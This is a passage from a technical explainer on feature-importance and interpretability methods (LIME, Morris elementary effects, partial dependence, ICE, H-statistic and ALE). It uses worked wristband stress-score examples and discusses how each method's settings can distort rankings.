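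A feature can matter to the model and still get a coefficient near zero. With binning on, this happens when the model's average output in the case's bin is about the same as its average across the other bins combined. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a case near the middle. With four bins per feature, LIME gave clearly nonzero coefficients. With five, the case fell into the middle bin of every feature, and all ten coefficients were close to zero. Each feature's average value is 0 in the middle bin and also 0 across the other four bins, whose averages are −8, −4, 4 and 8.

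The default quartiles can have the same effect on skewed data. If a feature follows an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the average of its third quartile equals its overall average. When LIME explains a linear model, its coefficient for that feature will therefore be close to zero for about a quarter of all cases, however steep the model's slope is.

The kernel width can also hide a feature in some versions of LIME. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a version that keeps the bins but weights rows by their actual distance from the case. They used it to explain the function 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. Their later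 analysis showed that the standard software's weights do not cause this problem for linear models.

LIME can also give a large coefficient to a feature that has no effect near the case being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree on a function of two features that was flat except for one bump. LIME gave the first feature a large positive coefficient even at points far from the bump, where the function was flat, if their value for that feature fell within the bump's range. The coefficient reflected the higher average output in that range rather than the model's behaviour near the case.

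Later papers extend the theory to text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives an explicit limit for LIME's explanations and shows that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, a property that also holds for tabular data. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients, which average a model's slopes along a path from a reference image to the image being explained.

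### What local R² checks

The software reports a local R² with each explanation. This is the share of the weighted variation in the original model's outputs, across the perturbed rows, that the linear model reproduces. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit on those rows, and 0 means the linear model fits no better than a constant.

A low R² is a useful warning. In the alarm example, R² falls from 0.96 to 0.29 when the kernel is too wide. But a high R² doesn't guarantee the right slope, because it measures the fit across all the weighted rows. In this example most of those rows lie below the wearer's heart rate, and the slope is 3.2 when it should be 4, even with an R² of 0.96.

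With binning on, R² can be low even for a perfectly linear model. In the heart rate example, if all rows count equally, R² is about 0.60 for a wearer in the highest quartile and only 0.02 for one in the third. The linear surrogate's only input is whether a row is in the wearer's quartile, and for the third quartile this explains almost none of the variation in the score. The coefficient of +2.5 is still the correct difference between the averages.

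A stable R² does not guarantee stable coefficients either. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used LIME, with binning off, to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people. The median R² was 0.545. When Patel rounded everyone's age to one of three values before it reached the model, the median R² was 0.544, but age's coefficient typically changed about three times as much as it did between two ordinary runs. Turning on LIME's own binning raised the median R² to about 0.62, though the coefficients then measured something else.

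*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) also found that different sampling choices could change the coefficients and rankings without a comparable change in fit on fresh perturbed rows. A high R² is therefore not enough to show that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well, because another neighbourhood might give an equally good fit and a different ranking. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, goes too far in drawing that conclusion from a high R².

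### Why the coefficients need not add up to the prediction

KernelSHAP forces its linear model to match the prediction being explained, but LIME treats the explained case as one row among thousands, so its linear model can give a different value there. With the wide kernel in the alarm example, LIME's line gives 2.24 at x = 2, where the model's output is 4. The software returns the line's value at the explained case, so the user can compare it with the model's output.

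Binning makes an exact match impossible in general, because people in the same quartiles get the same coefficients but may have different predictions. Sarpong and Commey note more broadly that LIME's kernel does not satisfy the Shapley conditions. Without binning, the coefficients are slopes, so adding them up makes no sense.

The linear model's intercept can also absorb changes in the prediction. In Patel's experiment, people whose predicted probability changed more tended to have larger changes in age's SHAP value, with Spearman correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. For LIME, the correlations were about 0.10. An analyst can still rank features by their LIME coefficients, but can't use them to claim that "heart rate accounts for 12 of the 30 points", for example.

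### From one prediction to a ranking

The simplest way to get a global ranking is to explain many cases and average the absolute coefficients. *Why model why?* (2020) aggregated fifty explanations to compare four classifiers. Averaging can remove some of the differences between settings. In the heart rate example, the binned coefficients range from −10.8 to +12.5, but their average absolute value is 7.5, close to the slope of 7.

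The average also depends on how many features each explanation contains. If a model has 30 features and the software reports ten, the other 20 usually count as zero for that case. A feature that always ranks eleventh then gets a global score of zero, lower than a feature that ranks in the top ten only once.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a different approach, SP-LIME (submodular pick), which selects a few representative cases for a person to read. It first gives each feature a global importance:

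importance of feature j = √(Σ |coefficient of j in case i|), summed over all cases i

The square root doesn't change the order, so this ranking matches the one from averaging. SP-LIME then picks cases one at a time, each time choosing the case whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet in a chosen explanation. This greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the coverage of the best possible selection.

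SP-LIME needs short explanations. If every explanation gives every feature a nonzero coefficient, the first case chosen covers them all and SP-LIME has no basis for choosing the second. This can easily happen with a sensor model of ten or fewer features, because the software reports up to ten by default.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether SP-LIME's selection helps people judge text classifiers, and found that it does. They showed crowd workers explanations of six documents, with six words each, and asked them to choose between two classifiers. The classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Workers identified the classifier that did better on the web pages more often when SP-LIME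 chose the documents than when the researchers picked them at random.

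## Morris analysis: changing one input at a time

SHAP and LIME can use thousands of queries, which is too many for a simulator that takes several minutes per run. Morris wanted to find the influential inputs of such a simulator in as few runs as possible. His method does not assume that only a few inputs matter, that the output always moves in the same direction as an input rises, or that a simple polynomial approximates the simulator well.

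Changing each input in turn from a single baseline setting takes the least computation, but it shows only how the model behaves near that baseline. Morris analysis repeats this process from many random starting points.

### The design and its cost

1. The analyst sets a minimum and a maximum for each of the k inputs, and the software rescales each range to run from 0 to 1.
2. The software places p equally spaced levels on each range. With the common choice of p = 4, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
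3. It picks a random point on this grid and runs the model there.
4. It changes one input by a fixed step Δ and runs the model again. It leaves that input at its new value and changes another, in random order, until every input has moved once. This sequence of k + 1 points is a trajectory.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has r trajectories.

Each step yields one elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ)] / Δ

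The usual step is Δ = p / [2(p − 1)], which is 2/3 for p = 4 levels. An input can move only between 0 and 2/3 or between 1/3 and 1, so the analysis uses all four levels equally often.

A trajectory takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect for each of the k inputs, so an analysis with r trajectories takes r(k + 1) runs. Computing each effect from its own pair of runs would require 2rk. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) gives the usual number of trajectories as 10 to 50. It analyses a model of atmospheric sulphur chemistry with 56 inputs, using ten trajectories for a total of 570 runs. At one to five minutes per run, this takes about ten hours to two days.

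### Why effects cancel in μ

Morris summarised each input's elementary effects by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. The mean has a weakness that a small example makes clear. Suppose a wristband computes

stress score = 45 + 9s + 45h(1 − 2m)

where h, s and m are heart rate, skin conductance and movement, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A fast pulse raises the score of someone sitting still and lowers the score of someone moving fast, since exercise then explains the pulse. Two trajectories might look like this:

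| Trajectory | Step | Score before | Score after | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from h = 0, s = 0, m = 0 | h rises to 2/3 | 45 | 75 | +45 |
| | s rises to 2/3 | 75 | 81 | +9 |
| | m rises to 2/3 | 81 | 41 | −60 |
| 2, from h = 1/3, s = 1/3, m = 1/3 | m rises to 1 | 53 | 33 | −30 |
| | h rises to 1 | 33 | 3 | −45 |
| | s rises to 1 | 3 | 9 | +9 |

Heart rate has effects of +45 and −45, so its μ is zero, below the 9 of skin conductance. Campolongo and colleagues therefore proposed μ*, the mean of the absolute effects. Averaged over the whole grid, the three measures are:

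| Input | μ | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | −45 | 45 | 33.5 |
| Heart rate | 0 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Skin conductance | 9 | 9 | 0 |

μ* discards the sign, but the same runs also give μ, so the analyst can compare the two. If they are equal in size, as for movement and skin conductance, the sampled effects all have the same sign. A large μ* with a μ near zero means that the input raises the output in some places and lowers it in others.

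Campolongo and colleagues used a standard test function with 12 inputs to show how severe the cancellation can be. Most inputs, including some important ones, had a μ of exactly zero, whereas μ* ranked the inputs well after only 130 runs. They also improved the sampling by generating 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and running the model only on a set that is well spread out.

Because μ* uses absolute values, it also works for groups of inputs that are changed together. Grouping reduces the number of model runs to r(g + 1), where g is the number of groups, but inputs in the same group share one score.

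### Reading a μ*–σ plot

Analysts usually plot each input as a point, with μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical. An input near the origin has little effect anywhere in its range. An input far to the right and close to the horizontal axis has a large effect that stays about the same whatever values the other inputs take, as in a weighted sum. A large σ means the effect varies across the input space.

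σ does not show why the effect varies. Suppose one input enters a model as 30x². Its elementary effect is 20 for a step from 0 to 2/3 and 40 for a step from 1/3 to 1. Another input enters as 20x(1 + z), where z is a switch that is off (0) in half the runs and on (1) in the other half. Its effect is 20 with the switch off and 40 with it on. Both inputs have a μ* of 30 and a σ of 10, though the first has a curved effect and no interaction, while the second has a straight-line effect that depends on z.

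An analyst with enough trajectories can separate nonlinearity from interaction by comparing only steps that move the input between the same two levels. If those effects still differ, the input must interact with another input.

### What μ* has to do with slopes and variance

An elementary effect is a slope measured over a long step. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* (Sobol’ and Kucherenko, 2009) proves that as the steps shrink and the number of points grows, μ* approaches the average absolute slope of the model over the input space. With ordinary step sizes the two can differ a lot. The function |4x − 2| has a slope of −4 or +4 everywhere except at its lowest point. A step of 2/3 always crosses that point, so the fall and the rise partly cancel, and μ* is 2 although the average absolute slope is 4.

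Many sensitivity analysts prefer to rank inputs by Sobol' total indices. An input's total index is the share of the output's variance that involves that input, either alone or through interactions. These indices usually need far more runs than μ*, which makes a link between the two useful. Sobol’ and Kucherenko proved that, for independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1,

total index of input i ≤ νᵢ / (π²D)

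where νᵢ is the average squared slope and D is the output's variance. A small enough νᵢ therefore guarantees that an input is unimportant. A small μ* gives a similar guarantee only if the analyst also knows a limit on how steep the model can be, because a brief, very steep stretch adds little to an average slope.

The inequality sets a ceiling and says nothing about order. Sobol’ and Kucherenko give a counterexample with four inputs:

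f = (x₁ − ½) + (x₂ − ½) + (x₃ − ½) + (x₄ − ½) + 50(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)⁵

| Input | Total index | Average squared slope | Average absolute slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.289 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| x₂ | 0.289 | 3.26 | 1.40 |
| x₃ and x₄ (each) | 0.237 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By squared slope, x₂ looks more important than x₁ and x₃ combined, but x₁ and x₂ have the same total index. The absolute slope, which μ* approximates, exaggerates the importance of x₂ less but still ranks it above x₁. This happens because the fifth power makes the output very steep in x₂ near the ends of the range and nearly flat elsewhere. Yang (2025), in *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link*, derives a similar upper bound for an entropy-based measure, which suits outputs with very skewed distributions better than variance does.

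### Only a screening method?

No theorem guarantees that the Morris ranking is correct, so some analysts use Morris analysis only for screening. They discard the inputs with negligible effects and study the rest with a method that needs more computation. There is good evidence for this use. In the sulphur model, Campolongo and colleagues found that the 14 inputs Morris analysis ranked last together accounted for less than 1% of the variance of each of the five outputs.

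Paleari, Movedi and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis using Morris*, tested whether the method also ranks influential inputs reliably. They compared it with E-FAST, a method that estimates total indices, on three crop models simulating rice. Morris analysis needed less than 3% as many runs as E-FAST. For parameters that govern crop growth, the two rankings agreed significantly at the 5% level in all three models. For parameters that govern the timing of development, they agreed at the 5% level in one model and only at the 10% level in the other two. Paleari and colleagues conclude that Morris analysis is a suitable alternative for ranking. But a significant result shows only that two rankings agree more than they would by chance, so neighbouring inputs could still be in the wrong order.

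Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, also found generally high agreement among seven methods applied to three environmental simulators with six to 13 inputs in the final analyses. But they ranked the Morris results by √(μ*² + σ²), which places inputs higher when their effects vary. In the wristband example, heart rate has a μ* of 30 but scores 45 by this formula, so it would rank above an input with a constant effect of 40. Ranking by μ* alone would reverse that order.

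Other methods may rank inputs better when a model is fast enough to run more often. *Tree based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis* reports that Extra-Trees, a relative of the random forest, compared favourably with Morris analysis at reproducing Sobol' total effects in three test cases, including a model of the H1N1 pandemic.

Chance also affects the ranking, especially with ten trajectories. In the wristband example, movement has a true μ* of 45 and heart rate 30, but heart rate would tie with or overtake movement in about one in eight ten-trajectory analyses. Skin conductance would almost always rank last. SALib, a widely used Python library for sensitivity analysis, reports a confidence interval for each μ*, calculated by resampling the elementary effects. If two inputs' intervals overlap widely, the analyst should treat their order as undecided, so that the analysis ranks inputs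 in tiers.

### Applying it to a trained model

Morris analysis does not require a simulator. InterpretML, an open-source toolkit for explaining machine-learning models, includes a Morris explainer built on SALib, and its *Explain Blackbox Classifiers* shows how to apply Morris analysis, LIME, SHAP and partial dependence to the same classifier. InterpretML's *Morris Sensitivity Analysis* describes the method as a common way to screen inputs for further analysis. Salesforce's *Morris sensitivity analysis* documents a similar tool that accepts only continuous features.

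SALib divides each change in output by the size of the input's step on a 0-to-1 scale, so μ* depends on the minimum and maximum the analyst chose for that input. If a stress score rises by 0.5 points per beat per minute, heart rate has a μ* of 80 with a range of 40 to 200 and a μ* of 20 with a range of 60 to 100. An input with a μ* of 30 would rank below heart rate in the first analysis and above it in the second. If the analyst uses the smallest and largest recorded values as the range, one faulty sensor reading of 250 beats per minute can move heart rate up the list, so percentiles of the data are safer.

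Without rescaling, the result also depends on the inputs' units. In their documentation for *morris*, a function in R's sensitivity package, Pujol and Weber strongly recommend turning scaling on. Newman and colleagues found the choice of ranges critical even for simulators with well-understood inputs. In their crop model, some combinations of input values produced an implausibly dense leaf canopy, so they narrowed the ranges and ran the analysis again.

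**Tree-based models.** The output of a random forest or boosted tree model is constant between split points and jumps at each one. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the theory that links μ* to slopes doesn't apply. Morris analysis can still detect the jumps because its steps are long, but μ* depends on where a jump falls relative to the grid. If the model's output jumps by 20 points at a heart rate in the middle of the range, every step of 2/3 of the range crosses the jump. μ* is then 30 and σ is zero, as they would be for a straight line that rises 30 points over the range. If the jump is a fifth of the way up, steps from 0 to 2/3 cross it but steps from 1/3 to 1 do not, and μ* falls to 15.

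Shorter steps at random positions would remove this dependence on the grid but would rarely cross the jump. With a step of 1% of the range, only about one step in a hundred would cross it. A run of ten trajectories would miss it about 90% of the time and give heart rate a μ* of zero.

Morris analysis often tests a model on unrealistic rows. The usual grid has four levels for each input, and two of them are the ends of that input's range. With ten inputs, an average of five are therefore at their minimum or maximum at each point, which almost never happens in recorded data. The grid also ignores correlations between inputs. A trained model must extrapolate at such points, so a high μ* may come mostly from regions where nobody would use the model.

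### How it compares with other global methods

van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*, tested Morris analysis against nine alternatives, including Sobol' indices, linear regression and random forest importance. They first measured stability. They ran each method on 24 benchmark functions with 2 to 64 inputs and between 128 and about 33,000 samples, and repeated everything ten times. Morris scores changed least between small samples and the largest one. As the paper points out, this is not evidence of accuracy, because a method that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

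To test accuracy, the researchers compared each method's ranking with the true coefficients of random linear functions with up to 8,192 inputs, many of which had no effect. Morris analysis and linear regression did best. The researchers note that linear functions give linear regression an unfair advantage. Morris analysis benefits just as much, because every elementary effect of a linear function equals the input's coefficient, so a single trajectory recovers the exact ranking. The result is therefore little evidence of accuracy on models with curved effects or interactions. The experiments also left out SHAP, partly because of how much computation it requires.

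In a harder test from the same paper, on plant breeding, van Stein and colleagues simulated 1,000 plants, each with 27,205 genetic markers. Only 20 of the markers affected the trait of interest, partly through interactions. They trained a neural network on 80% of the plants, ten times with different random seeds, and analysed each network with ten trajectories, which took 272,060 queries per network. The major peaks in μ* were all at or near markers that affected the trait, but some of the 20 markers had low scores. Changing the markers in groups of about 200 gave consistent results with 1,390 queries.

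The low scores may accurately describe the network, since a network trained on 800 plants may never have learned to use those markers. A high score for a marker next to a true one may also be accurate, because plants inherit neighbouring markers together and the network can use one in place of another.

### A local version

Morris analysis is a global method, but it becomes local if every trajectory starts at the input being explained. *Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2025) describes such a version, SensX. It draws a random end point from a box around the explained input and switches the features to their end-point values one at a time, in random order. It divides the absolute change in output at each switch by the distance the feature moved, then averages the results over many trajectories.

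This resembles permutation sampling for SHAP, but SHAP keeps the sign of each change, does not divide by the distance, and usually uses a row from the data instead of a random point. SensX therefore estimates sensitivity per unit of change, not a share of the prediction.

The software also chooses the size of the box. It tries 50 sizes, from a small neighbourhood up to the full range of the training data, and runs the model at 1,000 random points in each. It then picks the size beyond which the median output stops changing much.

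Aggarwal and colleagues compared SensX with SHAP on four artificial classification tasks with ten features, where they knew which features determined the label. They explained 1,000 cases per task, repeated this with 100 random seeds, and counted how often all the top-ranked features were relevant. SensX did better throughout, with a median accuracy up to 52% higher, and ran 21 to 158 times faster. However, they tried seven settings for SensX and only three for SHAP. They reported results for the most accurate setting of each, which an analyst couldn't identify this way without already knowing the relevant features.

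SensX explained an image classifier with 150,528 inputs using at most 10 gigabytes of memory and seven minutes per trajectory, while SHAP would have needed at least 33 terabytes of memory. For a photograph that the model had classified as smiling with 99% confidence, the highest-scoring inputs were around the mouth. Randomly changing the top 1% of inputs was enough to bring the model's median confidence below 50%. For a second model, which detected eyeglasses, the top 26% had to be changed.

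## Partial dependence: averaging over the other features

Unlike Morris analysis, partial dependence shows the shape of the relation between a feature and the average output. For example, it can show whether a stress score rises steadily with heart rate, levels off, or stays flat up to some threshold. Friedman noted that the approach works for any "black box" prediction method, not just boosted trees.

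### The algorithm on three rows

The partial dependence of the output on feature j, at the value v, is

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(v, other features of row i), summed over all N rows

To compute it, the software does the following:

1. It takes a list of values for the feature, called the grid.
2. It copies the dataset and overwrites the feature's whole column with the first grid value.
3. It runs the model on every row and averages the predictions.
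4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each grid value and plots the averages.

Suppose a wristband's score starts at 20. Each beat per minute above 60 adds 1 point if the wearer is still but only 0.25 points if the wearer is moving. The data consist of three recorded minutes:

| Minute | Heart rate | Movement | Score | Score at 60 | Score at 80 | Score at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Still | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
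| B | 80 | Still | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 100 | Moving | 30 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Average | | | 30 | 20 | 35 | 50 |

The partial dependence curve for heart rate has the values 20, 35 and 50. Its slope is 0.75 points per beat, which is the average of the slopes for the three minutes.

The scores for the minutes as recorded rise from 20 to 40 and then fall to 30, because the wearer was moving when the pulse was fastest. A plot of those scores against heart rate would mix the effects of heart rate and movement. Friedman averaged over all the rows to avoid this. If the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the partial dependence curve equals that feature's function plus a constant and, after centring, matches its SHAP values. But when features are correlated, some of the overwritten rows may be unrealistic.

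A grid of 50 values and 10,000 rows of data require 500,000 queries per feature. Friedman suggested a subsample of the rows, and gave a shortcut for trees that needs no data. The shortcut follows the branches as TreeSHAP does, treating every feature except the chosen one as absent. The branch weights come only from rows that reached each split, so the result can differ from the row-by-row average when features are correlated.

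### From a curve to a score

Partial dependence curves don't rank features by themselves. Friedman ranked features by how much each feature's splits improved the trees, then drew curves for the top few. Padmanabhan and colleagues similarly recommend partial dependence for seeing how a change in one variable affects predicted risk, and other methods for finding the most important variables.

The usual score for a feature is the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve. For heart rate, the curve's values are 20, 35 and 50, so the score is 15. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* shows that in a linear model whose features are independent and spread evenly over the same range, each feature's score is proportional to the size of its coefficient.

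The paper also tested the score on a neural network trained on 500 simulated examples with ten features, only five of which affected the outcome. The curve-based score ranked those five highest, while two methods based on the network's internal weights each ranked an irrelevant feature above one of the five. Two of the five features interacted, but both also had main effects, so their curves weren't flat.

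The paper's score for categorical features, a quarter of the curve's range, can be far too low if there are only two categories. In the wristband example, the average score is 40 with every minute set to "still" and 25 with every minute set to "moving". A quarter of the range is 3.75, but the standard deviation of the two values is 10.6. A continuous feature with a score of 5 would therefore rank above movement if movement is scored by a quarter of the range, but below it if movement is scored by the standard deviation.

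An analyst can avoid mixing the two measures by using the full range for every feature, which gives 30 for heart rate and 15 for movement. But the range depends only on the curve's highest and lowest points, so a narrow spike counts as much as a steady rise of the same height.

### How the grid and the rows change the score

*Automated Dependence Plots* (2019) notes that partial dependence plots usually run from a feature's minimum to its maximum. The curve's standard deviation then gives rare values as much weight as common ones. For example, the earlier stress score depends on heart rate only above 120 beats per minute, where 2% of the recorded minutes lie. Suppose its curve rises by 1 point for each additional beat per minute from 120 to 200, and those minutes are spread evenly over that range.

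| Points at which the analyst evaluates the curve | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nine evenly spaced values from 40 to 200 | 30.7 | 80 |
| Every whole number from 40 to 200, once each | 26.1 | 80 |
| The 10th, 20th, … 90th percentiles of the recorded minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Every recorded minute, so that common values count more | 6.5 | 80 |

A second feature with a standard deviation of 10 on every grid would rank below heart rate in the first two cases and above it in the last two. The evenly spaced grids are suited to finding out what the model could do anywhere in the range. Weighting by recorded minutes is better for explaining why the predictions in the data vary.

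Outliers can also distort the score, and *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* suggests the median absolute deviation as a more robust alternative. That would be a poor choice here because more than half of the evenly spaced points lie on the flat part of the curve, so heart rate would get a score of zero.

A feature's score also depends on the rows used in the average if the model has interactions. In the three-minute example, heart rate scores 15. It would score 20 if the wearer had been still for all three minutes and 5 if the wearer had been moving throughout.

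### Flat curves and individual curves

A product of two features can have flat partial dependence curves, and so can a feature that raises predicted risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the other half. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 examples of such a case:

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ × [1 if x₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0] + noise

All three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of x₂ is +5 when x₃ is at least zero and −5 otherwise. Goldstein and colleagues trained boosted trees on the data, and in the partial dependence plot x₂ appeared to have no meaningful relationship with the prediction.

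For the formula itself, the partial dependence curves of x₂ and x₃ are exactly flat. A score based on these curves would therefore rank x₁ first, although the output is 25 times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁.

Friedman suggested checking the average against the curves of a few randomly chosen rows. Goldstein and colleagues later developed this into individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which show one curve per row. In the wristband table, the last three columns give the ICE curve of each minute, and the partial dependence curve is their average. For x₂, some ICE curves rise and others fall.

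ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a chosen point, usually the feature's minimum, so that all the curves start at zero. If the curves coincide, the feature has no interactions in the model. Goldstein and colleagues drew one for a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but the centred curves rose in some neighbourhoods and fell in others. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested a reason, because predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few.

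Medical models can have the same problem. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* describes a model that estimates the probability of surgery to lengthen a patient's calf muscle. A stiff ankle may be a reason to operate, but its effect on the estimate may vary with age. A partial dependence plot for ankle movement would not show that variation because it averages over all ages.

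An analyst can also rank features by computing the standard deviation of each ICE curve and averaging the results for each feature. In the simulated formula, x₂ would then score 25 times as high as x₁. The score now includes interactions as well as main effects.

### The H-statistic

ICE curves can reveal that a feature interacts with something, but they don't directly identify the other feature. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed the H-statistic, which measures the interaction between a given pair:

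H² = Σ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σ PDⱼₖ², with both sums over the rows of data

PDⱼₖ is the joint partial dependence, which fixes both features and averages over the rest. The software first centres each function to average zero over the data. H² is the share of the joint function's variance that the sum of the two single-feature curves does not reproduce. It is 0 if the features do not interact and 1 if they affect the prediction only through their interaction, as x₂ and x₃ do in the simulated formula.

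The three-minute wristband example has only two features, so the joint function is the score itself:

| Minute | Centred score | Heart rate curve | Movement curve | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −15 | +5 | 0 |
| B | +10 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| C | 0 | +15 | −10 | −5 |

The squared remainders add up to 50 and the squared scores to 200, so H² is 0.25.

A second version of the statistic measures the interaction between one feature and all the others together. With many features, the analyst can use this version first to find which features interact at all, and then test only pairs of those features.

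A trained model may contain interactions that it picked up from noise, so a nonzero H² is weak evidence of interactions in the process that generated the data. Friedman and Popescu therefore estimate what values of H² to expect when that process has no interactions. They fit an additive model, create artificial outcomes by adding its shuffled errors to its predictions, retrain the full model on those outcomes, and compute H² again. They repeat this many times to get a distribution of H² values.

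H² is also a share of the variance in two features' joint partial dependence, so it can be large even when both features hardly matter. This probably explains a failure in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*. The paper reports boosted trees trained on data with one true interaction, for which the H-statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest. The joint function of such a pair has almost no variance, so the tiny remainder left after subtracting the individual effects can be a large part of it. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's output instead when the aim is to find influential interactions.

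### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the main alternative to partial dependence. An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve adds up small changes in the output, each calculated only from rows where the feature already has a similar value:

1. The software divides the feature's range into intervals, usually with about equal numbers of rows. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a framework for rule-based prediction, uses 20.
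2. For each row in an interval, it runs the model with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, leaving the other features as recorded.
3. It averages the differences within each interval.
4. It adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. It shifts the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

In the wristband example, suppose the intervals are 60 to 80 and 80 to 100. Minutes A and B fall in the first interval, and the score rises by 20 for each. Only minute C falls in the second, where its score rises by 5. Before the final shift, the ALE curve is therefore 0 at 60, 20 at 80 and 25 at 100. The partial dependence curve rises by 15 over each interval because it averages over all three minutes in both intervals.

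ALE needs two model queries per row, regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence needs one query per row for each grid value, so a 50-point curve takes 25 times as many queries as ALE.

Both methods recover the correct curves for an additive model, but opposite effects can cancel in both. In the simulated formula, x₂ also has a flat ALE curve, because the rises and falls average out in every interval. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, score main effects by the variance of the ALE curve over the data. They add a second score that accumulates the differences along many separate paths before averaging, so it also captures interactions. A large gap between the two scores indicates that a feature interacts strongly with others.

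### When the curve has a causal reading

Partial dependence describes the model, but under some conditions it also estimates what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Friedman's formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects from observational data. The match requires two conditions on the other features in the model:

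- None of them is an effect of the feature of interest.
- Together they block every "back-door path", a route in the causal diagram that links the feature to the outcome through an arrow pointing into the feature. In the simplest case, this means that the model includes every common cause of the two.

The model must also predict well, so that it approximates the real relation. The data alone can't establish the two conditions, so the analyst needs outside knowledge of what causes what. Zhao and Hastie stress that the plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

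Many sensor models fail the second condition. For example, a model may predict stress from skin conductance, but stress raises skin conductance. The causal arrow therefore runs from the outcome to the feature, and adjusting for other features cannot block it.

Air pollution and house prices are a more plausible case. Zhao and Hastie trained three models on the Boston data and assumed that pollution does not affect the other features, such as crime and the number of rooms. In the curves, prices appeared insensitive to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, where prices dropped. Zhao and Hastie left open whether the drop was causal or due to a common cause missing from the data.

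If the first condition fails, the curve may leave out part of the effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024) propose *Causal Dependence Plots*, which let the other features change as a causal model predicts. In one of their examples, a model predicts graduates' starting salaries from parental income and school funding, and income also affects funding. The partial dependence curve for income holds funding at its recorded values, so it omits any effect of income on salaries that comes through better-funded schools.

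## The four rankings computed for one simple model

When two rankings differ in practice, the cause may be random sampling, a software setting or a real difference between the methods. If a model has a short formula, an analyst can calculate every score exactly, which rules out random sampling. The features in both models below are independent, so knowing one feature's value gives no information about the others.

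### A linear model

Let the model be a weighted sum, f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. Each method then multiplies the size of a feature's weight by some measure of how much the feature varies:

| Method | Score of feature j |
|---|---|
| SHAP, mean absolute attribution | \|βⱼ\| × mean absolute deviation (average distance from the mean) |
| Partial dependence, standard deviation of the curve | \|βⱼ\| × standard deviation |
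| LIME, standardised features without binning | \|βⱼ\| × standard deviation |
| Morris, inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | \|βⱼ\| × range |

Exact formulas for Shapley values are rare, and Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024) note that Lundberg and Lee's formula for this kind of model is one of the few. It gives feature j an attribution of βⱼ times the difference between the feature's value and its mean, and averaging the absolute value of this attribution over the data gives the first row. The partial dependence curve is a straight line with slope βⱼ, so its standard deviation over the recorded rows is |βⱼ| times the feature's standard deviation.

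LIME's linear surrogate can fit a linear model exactly, so without a penalty it finds the same slope at any kernel width. Standardising the feature multiplies that slope by the feature's standard deviation. In Morris analysis, every elementary effect of an input equals its weight times its range.

Suppose a model predicts a stress score that rises by 0.5 points for each beat per minute of heart rate and by 2 points for each unit of skin conductance. Heart rate is spread evenly from 60 to 100, and skin conductance from 1 to 13. The importance scores for heart rate and skin conductance are 5 and 6 by SHAP, 5.8 and 6.9 by partial dependence or LIME, and 20 and 24 by Morris analysis. All four methods rank skin conductance first, with a score about 20% higher than heart rate's.

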